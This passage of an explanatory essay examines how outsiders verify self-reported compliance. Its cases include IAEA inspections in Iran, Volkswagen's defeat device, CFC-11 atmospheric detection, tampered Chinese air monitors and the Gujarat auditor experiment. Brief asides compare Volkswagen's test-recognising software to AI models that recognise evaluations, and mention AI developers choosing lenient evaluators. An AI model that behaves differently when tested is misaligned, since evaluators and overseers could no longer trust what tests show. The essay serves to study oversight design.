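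The main response to Iraq was the Model Additional Protocol, approved by the agency's board in 1997, which states can choose to accept. States that accept it must also declare things that involve no nuclear material, such as factories making centrifuge parts, some kinds of research and the use of every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can take swipes and visit places beyond the routine ones, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The agency had long been able to request special inspections, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular place. The wider declarations and visits give it more chances to find such a reason.

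The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran that inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. The agency's head told its board in June 2025 that Iran had either not explained the particles or given explanations that were not technically credible, and that it had tried to clean up the sites. Swipes can thus reveal undeclared activity, but someone first has to work out where to take them.

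The agency's annual conclusions reflect this difference. For some states it concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, and for others only that the declared material did. The 2024 conclusions, as reproduced by Energy Jobline (2025), put 61 states in the narrower category because the agency was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material, and another 31 because they had no additional protocol in force. The agency no longer draws any conclusion for states that still use an old version of the agreement for countries with very little nuclear material, because that version limits its checks too much.

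### The cost of inspections

IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39 percent of the regular operating budget. Including capital spending, the IAEA bills member states €172.4 million for safeguards, according to its *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025).

IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2023, NEI Magazine reports. They carried out more than 3,000 verifications, which took an average of between four and five days each. The IAEA gives almost the same numbers of verifications and locations for 2024, and Xinhua reports nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025.

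Dividing the 2026 budget by 3,000 verifications gives about €57,000 each, or about €12,000 per day in the field if inspectors spend as much time there as in 2023. These averages include the cost of laboratories, cameras, satellite images and analysts in Vienna, but not the time that plant operators spend preparing for visits. The 14,000 field days, which exclude work in Vienna, are about three and a half times the working days spent on a year of greenhouse gas inventory reviews.

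The agency applies safeguards to a record amount of material and expects more as countries build reactors. But its members agreed to hold the 2026 budget at its 2025 level in euros, which meant cutting 3.8 percent a year from a proposal that would only have kept up with inflation.

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

An inspector checking for plutonium may also see a commercial process, the layout of a plant's defences or details that would help someone else build a weapon. States therefore negotiated rules for managed access, which let the host hide sensitive things that inspectors do not need to see. The host can cover equipment, switch off screens, put away papers or lead the inspectors along a fixed route. It can also let them choose a few rooms at random from a large building instead of opening every room.

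The additional protocol allows this to protect safety, security, commercial secrets and material that could help others make weapons. The arrangements must still let inspectors give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. If the host rules out one method, the two sides have to find another way to answer the same question.

The agency offered North Korea something similar in 1993. It said it had no interest in the non-nuclear side of a military site and would discuss ways to reduce security concerns, provided inspectors could still take samples. At the suspected waste building, inspectors could have followed a covered route to the basement and taken a few swipes there. North Korea refused even this, which made its claim about military secrets less persuasive but did not prove what the building contained.

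Managed access works best when the inspectors' question is narrow. To check whether there is reprocessing waste under a particular floor, they need access to one room and a few samples. To find out what a whole complex is for, they may need to see most of it, and each covered object then leaves some doubt. Samples can also reveal more than the host wants, so the two sides may agree that the laboratory will report only whether a particular substance is present. Evaluators who work inside AI companies also need access to things that their hosts want to keep secret.

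### When a state refuses access

The IAEA cannot force its way into a building. If a state refuses, the agency's director general reports to the board of 35 governments, which can declare access essential and urgent, find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. The outcome then depends on politics, and a refusal can last a long time, as in Iran.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, which by the agency's usual measure would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. On 30 July the agency reminded Iran that the agency's detection target was one month and that verification was overdue. The IAEA (2025) also reports that it offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns, as long as both sides kept to the safeguards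 agreement.

In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo, and inspectors returned to almost all the undamaged facilities but did not enter the bombed ones. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran argued in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats made it legally impossible to apply safeguards in the normal way. Later that month the agency stopped all inspections in Iran because of renewed fighting. It resumed them around the start of June with one visit, to the Bushehr power station.

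By then the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge about the material at the bombed sites, as it told its board in June (IAEA, 2026). The board called the lack of access a matter of compliance as well as proliferation concern. An interim peace accord between the United States and Iran that month seemed to offer a way to restore access. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, read the accord as giving inspectors access, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them.

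Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had still not let the IAEA inspect it by November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report on the plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

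Iran's security argument has some merit, because an inspection report showing which material had survived and where could help an attacker choose the next targets. But the same secrecy would protect a state that had moved the uranium to make a weapon, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. The agency therefore says only that it cannot rule out diversion, not that diversion took place.

A state that expects inspectors to find a violation will refuse the inspection if the penalty for refusing is smaller than the penalty for being caught. To prevent this, other governments have to punish refusal about as severely as a proven violation, which also punishes an honest state that refuses to protect real secrets. That is easier to justify if the honest state has been offered reasonable managed access. In Iran's case, much of the usual threat had already been carried out, since the sites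 had been bombed and UN sanctions had returned in September 2025.

Delaying an inspection can be almost as useful as refusing it. Grossi said inspectors would first check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing. If the seals are broken or buried under rubble, the inspectors will have to measure the uranium again, and they may never account for what the explosions scattered. North Korea's fuel rods lost their value as evidence in a few weeks.

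### Why a power to inspect can go unused

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW oversees, gives its members an even stronger power. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. In the 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1997, no state requested one.

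One explanation is that the threat of inspection is enough, because a government that knows inspectors could arrive at any site may decide not to build a secret chemical weapons plant. But the lack of inspections would look the same if governments had concluded that nobody would ever request one. In that case, the threat would deter no one, even if an inspection were certain to find a hidden plant.

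The accuser has good reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the other state can respond with a challenge of its own. The host also has time to clean up the site, because it can keep inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Once they are inside, it can use managed access to limit what they see.

The risk of finding nothing may be the greatest deterrent to requesting an inspection. Suppose an accuser is 70 percent sure that a site is illegal, and an inspection would find proof at an illegal site half the time. The inspection then has a 35 percent chance of finding proof and a 65 percent chance of finding none. If it finds none, the probability that the site is illegal is still 54 percent (0.35/0.65), but the owner can tell everyone that inspectors found nothing.

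Governments have often preferred less confrontational arrangements. When reports of chemical attacks came from Syria, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government's agreement. A state that demands a challenge inspection of another is also publicly accusing it. The IAEA, by contrast, initiates its own short-notice visits under the additional protocol and makes them in many countries where nobody suspects a violation. A host can therefore admit the inspectors without appearing guilty, and the agency does not have to find anything.

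## Measuring again without the reporting party

Iran can keep inspectors out of a bombed plant, but outsiders can measure much of what governments regulate without the reporting party's help. Anyone can buy a carmaker's cars, and gases from a factory drift across borders. To expose a false number, an outsider must be able to reach the thing being measured without permission, and the uncertainty of the new measurement must be smaller than the suspected gap between the reported and true values. Somebody with power over the reporting party must also act on the result.

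### A car that recognised the test

A carmaker has to report how much a new model pollutes, measured by a shared method, before selling it in the United States. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published sequence of speeds, and instruments analyse the exhaust. The limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and help form smog, was 0.043 grams per kilometre for the diesel cars that Volkswagen sold from the 2009 model year.

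Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel that met this limit and would also sell well, according to the statement of facts in the company's plea agreement with the Justice Department. Instead they wrote software that recognised the test's published speed sequence, so the car cleaned its exhaust properly during a test but reduced the cleaning on the road. The laboratory readings were accurate but did not reflect emissions in normal driving, so checking the laboratory's skill would not have exposed the cheating. AI models that recognise tests pose a similar problem for evaluators.

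The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the study that exposed the gap. It wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels could meet low limits, and it expected cars sold in America to prove this. It hired West Virginia University for about $69,000, after the university had originally proposed $194,000, as a member of the team recalls in slides on the case (Thiruvengadam (2019), in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*).

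*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 in California in spring 2013. The team fitted each car with a portable device that measured the concentration of pollutants in the exhaust and the exhaust flow, which together give grams per second. Dividing the total grams emitted by the distance driven gives grams per kilometre. The team drove most routes at least twice, with different drivers, so that the results would not depend on one person's driving style. The table shows the paper's average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre, with multiples of the legal limit in brackets.

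| Route | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 0.61 (14) | 0.34 (8) | 0.05 (1.1) |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.99 (23) | 0.81 (19) | 0.07 (1.6) |
| Mountain road near Los Angeles | 1.51 (35) | 0.67 (16) | 0.41 (10) |
| City, San Diego | 1.48 (34) | 0.68 (16) | not driven |
| City, San Francisco | not driven | 0.82 (19) | 0.05 (1.2) |
| Official test on rollers | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | not tested |

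In San Diego, the Jetta emitted 67 times as much per kilometre as it did on the rollers. A faulty instrument could not explain a gap of that size. The team had run the portable device alongside the laboratory's equipment while the Passat was on the rollers, and the device read only slightly lower, at 0.015 grams per kilometre against the laboratory's 0.018 over the official US test and 0.035 against 0.037 over the European test.

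Cold engines could not explain the excess emissions either. A diesel pollutes most in its first minutes, before the catalyst warms up, but the team started every route with a warm engine. For comparison, the BMW stayed close to the limit on the same city streets and exceeded it badly only in the mountains.

The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, and it averaged six times the limit. It met the limit on flat stretches with cruise control set at 120 kilometres per hour. An outsider who had tested only steady motorway driving might have concluded that the car was clean.

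Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone. They limited their conclusions to the three cars, which they did not identify by make, and suggested engineering reasons for the Passat's emissions, such as a catalyst that was too small. Thiruvengadam stresses that the team did not find a "defeat device", the legal term for a design that weakens emission controls in normal driving without a permitted reason. Testing three cars showed that the laboratory result did not hold on the road, but it did not explain why.

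### How a discrepancy became an admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before the final report. According to the statement of facts, supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October, employees told the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state regulator, that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference. The company also offered owners a software update that it presented as an improvement, but the update helped the car recognise a test by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does on rollers.

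CARB ran more tests of its own and asked increasingly specific questions. CARB and the EPA could also block sales, because a carmaker needs their certificates to sell a new model. Their threat not to certify the 2016 cars left Volkswagen with fewer options. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for another evasive meeting. The next day an employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September, almost 16 months after the university submitted its report.

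CARB at first asked about the company's larger 3-litre engines without measuring. In January 2015 it refused to certify the new models until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. That autumn CARB tried new screening tests that went beyond the standard ones, as it told Volkswagen in a letter on 2 November (California Air Resources Board, 2015). Volkswagen denied any wrongdoing that day, but within three weeks Audi conceded that these engines had a defeat device too.

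The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. That is about $7,300 per car, not counting the cost of buying cars back and compensating owners. The university's fee was tiny by comparison, though it excludes the cost of the regulators' long investigation. The cheating had gone on for about six years, so a large penalty did not deter it while the chance of detection seemed small. In November 2006, a supervisor who approved the software had told staff, in effect, not to get caught.

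US regulators responded by making their tests less predictable. A week after the scandal broke, EPA (2015) warned carmakers to expect extra tests under any conditions that drivers might reasonably encounter. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," an EPA official said, as quoted in NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*.

### Whether Europe's cars became cleaner

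Volkswagen had put the software in nearly 11 million cars worldwide, and EU countries recalled 8.5 million. The EU then changed the test and the rules on who could repeat it. Since 2018, a new type of car has had to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment, in addition to the laboratory test.

National authorities must also check cars already on sale, and the European Commission can run its own checks, as EUbusiness explains. Each country must make at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year, and at least a fifth of the checks must cover emissions. A country that registered two million new vehicles must therefore make at least 50 checks, including at least ten on emissions. Independent groups may test cars too, but the European Court of Auditors warned that the high cost might limit how often they do.

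The Commission's own laboratory found no failures in the standard laboratory and road tests it ran in 2023, though one car failed a durability test, according to the Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024). Some cars emitted a lot in unusual conditions, including a diesel that switched off part of its NOx control at high altitude, but national authorities had in principle approved these exceptions.

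This is encouraging, but a road test also has rules about speed, temperature and altitude, and a manufacturer can design a car around them. The auditors suggest testing some cars outside those limits. It is even better to measure cars without the driver's knowledge and in a way the car cannot detect.

Researchers in Slovenia made such measurements by following cars on ordinary roads in 2011, 2017 and 2023, usually for a minute or two each. An inlet at the window of their own car drew in the exhaust of the car ahead. The exhaust thins out as it travels, but NOx and carbon dioxide thin out equally, so their ratio stays the same. Carbon dioxide shows how much fuel the engine burned:

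NOx per kilogram of fuel = 860 × extra NOx / (0.273 × extra carbon dioxide)

Here 0.273 is the share of carbon in carbon dioxide by mass, and 860 is the number of grams of carbon in a kilogram of fuel. If the exhaust adds 100 milligrams of carbon dioxide and 0.225 milligrams of NOx to each cubic metre of air, the car emits about 7.1 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel.

That was the median for diesels built just before road tests were introduced. *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon* (Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median was 86 percent lower for cars built to the newer standards. The legal limit was the same for both groups, and only the test method had changed. The choice of where background air ends and exhaust begins can change a single result by about 25 percent, but such errors are too small to produce an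 86 percent fall across a group of cars.

Catalysts were improving over the same period, so the new test may not explain all of the improvement. But stricter limits on their own had done little. Roadside instruments across Europe recorded the same pattern between 2013 and 2023, and TU Dresden (2025) notes that NOx from new diesels had long risen even as the limits fell. Roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow showed large reductions, but most of the newer diesels still emitted more than the limit.

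The new tests did not affect cars already sold. Volkswagen had repaired about 80 percent of its recalled cars by July 2018, yet the dirtiest quarter of the older diesels in Slovenia showed no significant improvement from one emissions standard to the next. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates that 16 million cars with suspicious emissions, from various manufacturers, are still on the road in the EU and Britain. That estimate may be too high, because high emissions do not prove that a car has a defeat device and ICCT campaigns for cleaner transport. But even if the true number were half that, the authorities would have left most of the problem in place.

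### Estimating emissions of a banned gas from the air

A secret chemical plant, unlike a car, has to be found before it can be tested. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. One of them is CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Countries report their own production, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006, so a reviewer who read only the reports would have found nothing to question.

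The atmosphere offers a separate record because CFC-11 lasts a long time and spreads around the world. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 2 percent of it each year, so a molecule survives for about 50 years on average, the Associated Press (2018) explains. Scientists can therefore work out emissions from the amount in the air and how quickly it changes:

emissions = amount in the air / lifetime + yearly change in that amount

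Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of a gas that has a lifetime of 50 years, so 100,000 tonnes disappear each year. If the amount in the air falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, someone must have emitted 60,000. If it later falls by 27,000 tonnes a year, emissions have risen to about 73,000.

The estimated level of emissions depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. If the lifetime is 45 years instead of 50, the two estimates become 71,000 and 84,000 tonnes, but the increase is still 13,000 tonnes because the same error affects both years. The method is therefore much better at detecting a change than at establishing a total. For the same reason, CFC-11 still leaking from old refrigerators and foam does not invalidate the comparison, as long as it leaks at a fairly steady rate.

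The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration measures CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Its data showed that the decline in the gas slowed by about half after 2012. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. They concluded that somebody was probably producing the gas in secret.

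Another possible explanation was that winds had started to carry less CFC-11 up to the layers where sunlight destroys it, which would have left more in the air without any new emissions. Montzka and colleagues estimated that such changes could account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, as it would with a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, high CFC-11 readings had begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial chemicals.

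If the 5,000 tonnes is a standard uncertainty, an increase of 13,000 tonnes is 2.6 times as large, beyond the usual threshold of 2. An increase of 8,000 tonnes would have been only 1.6 times as large, so scientists could not have ruled out an honest explanation. A country could therefore break the ban by several thousand tonnes a year without the excess showing up clearly in the global figures.

### Finding where the gas came from

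Locating the source requires stations close enough to catch polluted air before it mixes with the rest of the atmosphere. Scientists use a transport model, a computer simulation of winds, to work out which places the air passed over on its way to a station. They also use it to calculate how much a given emission from each region would change each reading. They then work backward from the actual readings to estimate the emissions.

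With two regions, A and B, and two days of measurements, it might look like this:

Monday: 0.6A + 0.1B = 6.4

Tuesday: 0.1A + 0.4B = 2.6

On Monday the wind came mainly over region A, and on Tuesday mainly over region B. The only solution is A = 10 and B = 4, in thousands of tonnes a year. Real studies have thousands of readings and many more regions, and both the wind data and the readings contain errors. Scientists therefore start with a rough map of likely emissions and adjust it until it fits the readings. If the wind rarely blows from a region to a station, the estimate for that region stays close to the initial guess.

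Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which often lie downwind of China. They found that yearly emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with a standard uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. This increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and made up at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

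The rest remains unexplained. The researchers found no significant increase in other places that the stations could monitor, but large parts of the world had no station nearby that measured often enough. Some of the remainder could have come from a country too far from any station to be identified.

After the discovery, campaigners reported that Chinese foam factories were using the gas, and the Chinese government began a crackdown. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (standard uncertainty 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their 2008 to 2012 level. The Jeju and Hateruma stations recorded a similar return to earlier levels in eastern China. The air measurements cannot show whether the factories stopped because of the publicity, the crackdown or something else, but the timing strongly suggests that exposure played some part.

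The method was slow, however. Emissions started rising after 2012, the first paper appeared in May 2018, and it took another year to identify the region. The method also measures emissions, whereas the treaty bans production. Foam traps most of its CFC-11 for many years, so estimates of the extra amount stored in foam and other products by the start of 2020 range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. Measurements from the stations can show that somebody broke the ban, but they leave the amount produced uncertain by a factor of eight.

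### Methane alerts that few people answer

Satellites can trace some gases to a single site. Methane, the main component of natural gas, absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, so a large leak shows up in the sunlight reflected from the ground. Analysts estimate the mass of extra methane in the plume and then calculate how quickly the wind is carrying it away:

leak rate = mass of methane in the plume × wind speed / length of the plume

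If a methane plume is 1,000 metres long and contains 500 kilograms of gas, and the wind blows at 3 metres per second, the estimated leak rate is 1.5 kilograms per second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour. If the wind estimate is 30 percent too high, the estimated leak rate is also 30 percent too high. That error would matter for a national inventory, but not for an operator who only needs the leak's location to find a broken valve.

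The UN Environment Programme runs a service that uses these observations to warn governments and companies for free. It had sent over 3,500 alerts about sites in 33 countries by October 2025, OGN News reports. The share that received a response rose from 1 percent to 12 percent in a year. Since 2022 the programme had documented 25 cases in ten countries where somebody reduced the emissions. The true success rate is still very low, but it is probably higher than 25 in 3,500, because one repair can resolve several alerts and operators may fix leaks without telling anyone.

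More recent figures show little progress. The International Energy Agency (2026) also puts the global response rate at about 12 percent. *Big Oil's Big Methane Is Still a Big Problem*, a summary of UN figures by the campaign group Earthworks, reports a rate of 2 percent for the United States, which has plenty of money and expertise to fix leaks.

It is generous to assume that every response costs the operator something. Even then, with a 12 percent chance of a response, the inspection calculation requires that cost to be more than seven times what the operator gains by ignoring the leak. At 2 percent, it has to be 49 times the gain. CARB could stop Volkswagen from selling its new cars, but the UN programme can only send another message. Better satellites would find smaller leaks, but they would not change this.

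### Automatic air monitors in China

A government can also bypass a reporting party by taking over its instruments. Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution to the central government, which judged local officials partly on the results. In the early 2010s the central government began installing automatic monitors that sent readings directly to a national centre, so local staff no longer handled them first.

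Cities made the change on different dates, which allowed researchers to estimate how much the old figures had hidden. They compared reported pollution just before and just after each switch. Weather and factory output can change pollution gradually, or suddenly on a particular day, but they are unlikely to cause a jump on the switching date in city after city. A sudden increase on those dates therefore probably comes from the change in reporting. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

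In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 such comparisons for PM10, airborne particles less than a hundredth of a millimetre across. Reported concentrations rose immediately by 35 percent and stayed higher. If underreporting explains the whole rise, a city that had reported 100 had a true level of 135, so the old figures left out about 26 percent of the pollution.

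Some of the jump could come from the change of equipment, since a new monitor may read higher than the old one in the same air. But an earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues reports that the gap was larger in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. A difference between two instruments would not obviously depend on a city's income, and officials in heavily polluted cities had more to hide. Still, poorer cities may have had worse equipment and less training, so the pattern does not rule out honest error.

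The false figures also affected residents. After automation, they searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests they would have protected themselves sooner if they had known how bad the air was.

Automatic reporting did not end the cheating, because local officials could still get to the monitors. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the air inlets of a monitoring station with cotton yarn, which filtered out particles before they reached the instrument. A court sent several of them to prison. In Linfen, a coal city in northern China, people working for the local environment chief interfered with six stations about a hundred times in 2017 and 2018, and a court convicted 16 people.

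Such tampering takes more effort than writing down a lower number, and it leaves physical evidence. The central government can also compare nearby stations, since one with a blocked inlet will have unusually low readings on a hazy day. This works less well when officials tamper with several stations at once, as they did in Linfen. An outsider with a portable monitor on a nearby street could still notice the difference.

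## Choosing, paying and checking the inspector

China's central government took over the cities' air monitors because it did not trust the cities, then found that it could not fully trust the people with keys to the monitoring stations. Any check means trusting a reviewer, an inspector or a laboratory instead of the reporting party. The checker may also have reasons to give a wrong answer, most often because the reporting party chose and pays them.

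### Why a hired auditor goes easy

A factory that needs a clean report can often shop around for a lenient auditor, as can an AI developer that needs an outside evaluator. Auditors may lose a client if they report a violation and will probably get next year's contract if they overlook it, so they have a reason to be lenient even without a bribe. Honest audits also cost more, because the auditor has to take measurements rather than invent them. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel reviewed studies of financial, environmental and factory auditors and found that auditors were more lenient when they had worked for a client for a long time, could sell it other services or faced more competition.

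Some of the evidence comes from audits that clothing, electronics and toy brands use to check working conditions at their suppliers. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They counted violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and emergency exits. Every factory had at least two audits, so they could compare different auditors' results for the same factory.

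*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* found that audits reported fewer violations when the supplier paid instead of the brand, and when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams that were less experienced, less trained or all male also reported fewer. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base this on a factory's record, so better factories are unlikely to explain the lower counts when suppliers paid. But nobody repeated the audits, so the study cannot show which counts were more accurate. A team that reports more violations may be more thorough, or it may be citing trivial ones.

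### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) repeated private auditors' measurements, working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire these auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and wastewater, and reported to the regulator.

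Under the rules, an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

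The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random to move to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor.
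- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges did back-checks, which are repeat measurements to test the auditor. They returned unannounced to a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings and measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.

In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as judged by the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

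Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect a check. The legal limit for particles in boiler exhaust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows the share of particle readings just below that limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
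| New system | 39% | 14% |

The colleges' back-checks did not bunch below the limit as the auditors' readings did, which counts against two innocent explanations. If plants had cleaned their exhaust just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants narrowly meet, the back-checks would have bunched too. Under the old system, auditors put only 7 percent of these readings above the limit, while the colleges put 59 percent above it. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did, probably because making up a figure just below the limit cost little and attracted no attention.

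Across all pollutants, 56 percent of back-checks at plants under the old system met the legal limit, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining bunching shows.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new rules than under the old ones, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement.

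Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent when a plant was less than 50 percent over.

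The size of the average reduction depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although other samples from the same plants suggest those readings were genuine. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform, including pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive".

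### Which change made auditors honest

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and back-checks, because every plant under the new system got all four. The researchers thought the sample was too small to test them one by one, and some would probably do little alone. An auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could take the money without reporting more accurately. If plants still chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients even with back-checks.

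Only the accuracy pay started at a different time. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began. The timing suggests that the pay made auditors more honest. This evidence is weaker than the rest because anything else that changed for those plants at the start of 2010 could also have caused the jump.

There is also a hint that back-checks had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had previously had no reason to expect a back-check.

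### What back-checking one result in ten is worth

Suppose a false pass is worth 10,000 rupees to an auditor because it keeps the client, and exposure would cost 40,000 in penalties and lost work. Without back-checks, the auditor gains 10,000. Now suppose the regulator back-checks one result in ten, and a back-check exposes a false pass 80 percent of the time. The chance of detection is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the inspection calculation gives an expected gain of

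0.92 × 10,000 − 0.08 × 40,000 = 6,000 rupees

A false pass is still profitable. Back-checking one result in five reduces the gain to 2,000 rupees, and honesty becomes the better choice only when more than one in four results are back-checked. If a back-check costs as much as an audit, checking that many raises the total cost by over 25 percent, compared with 10 percent for checking one in ten.

A cheaper solution is to make the false pass less valuable. If someone else assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee, leniency no longer wins clients. The auditor might then gain only the 2,000 rupees saved by skipping some measurements. With one back-check in ten, the expected gain becomes

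0.92 × 2,000 − 0.08 × 40,000 = −1,360 rupees

The same back-checks are now enough. This may be why the Gujarat package worked, although the experiment cannot prove it.

Raising the penalty is another option, and in theory it costs nothing. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certificates, but this threat had little effect while nobody repeated their measurements. Heavy liability can also hurt honest auditors, because a plant's pollution may change in the ten days before a back-check. The Gujarat formula reduced this risk by averaging the differences over nine measures of air and water pollution, so that an auditor's pay did not depend on a single odd reading. Even so, auditors who face large penalties will probably charge more or avoid difficult clients.

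Back-checkers can become corrupt too. The colleges did not compete for these audits, which removed one temptation, but Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

### Choosing where to inspect

Alongside the audit reform, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested whether more visits by the regulator's own inspectors would help (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly.

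The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When it chose, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

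Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme violators. Twenty random inspections will find two of them on average. If the regulator can name 30 suspects that include six of the violators, 20 inspections among those suspects will find four on average. The regulator's suspicions can therefore be useful without being very accurate. They were not very accurate in this case, since the study describes the regulator's information on pollution as poor.

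Random choice therefore seems to help more in deciding who inspects than in deciding what they inspect. But under targeting, a plant with a good reputation can expect to be left alone, and an official who decides whom to visit can do favours. Adding a few random visits would give every plant some chance of being inspected and show the regulator what the targeted visits miss.

### Inspecting the auditors

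In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It visits firms with at least 100 such clients every year and those with fewer at least once every three years. Its mandate also covers foreign auditors whose clients have shares listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in.

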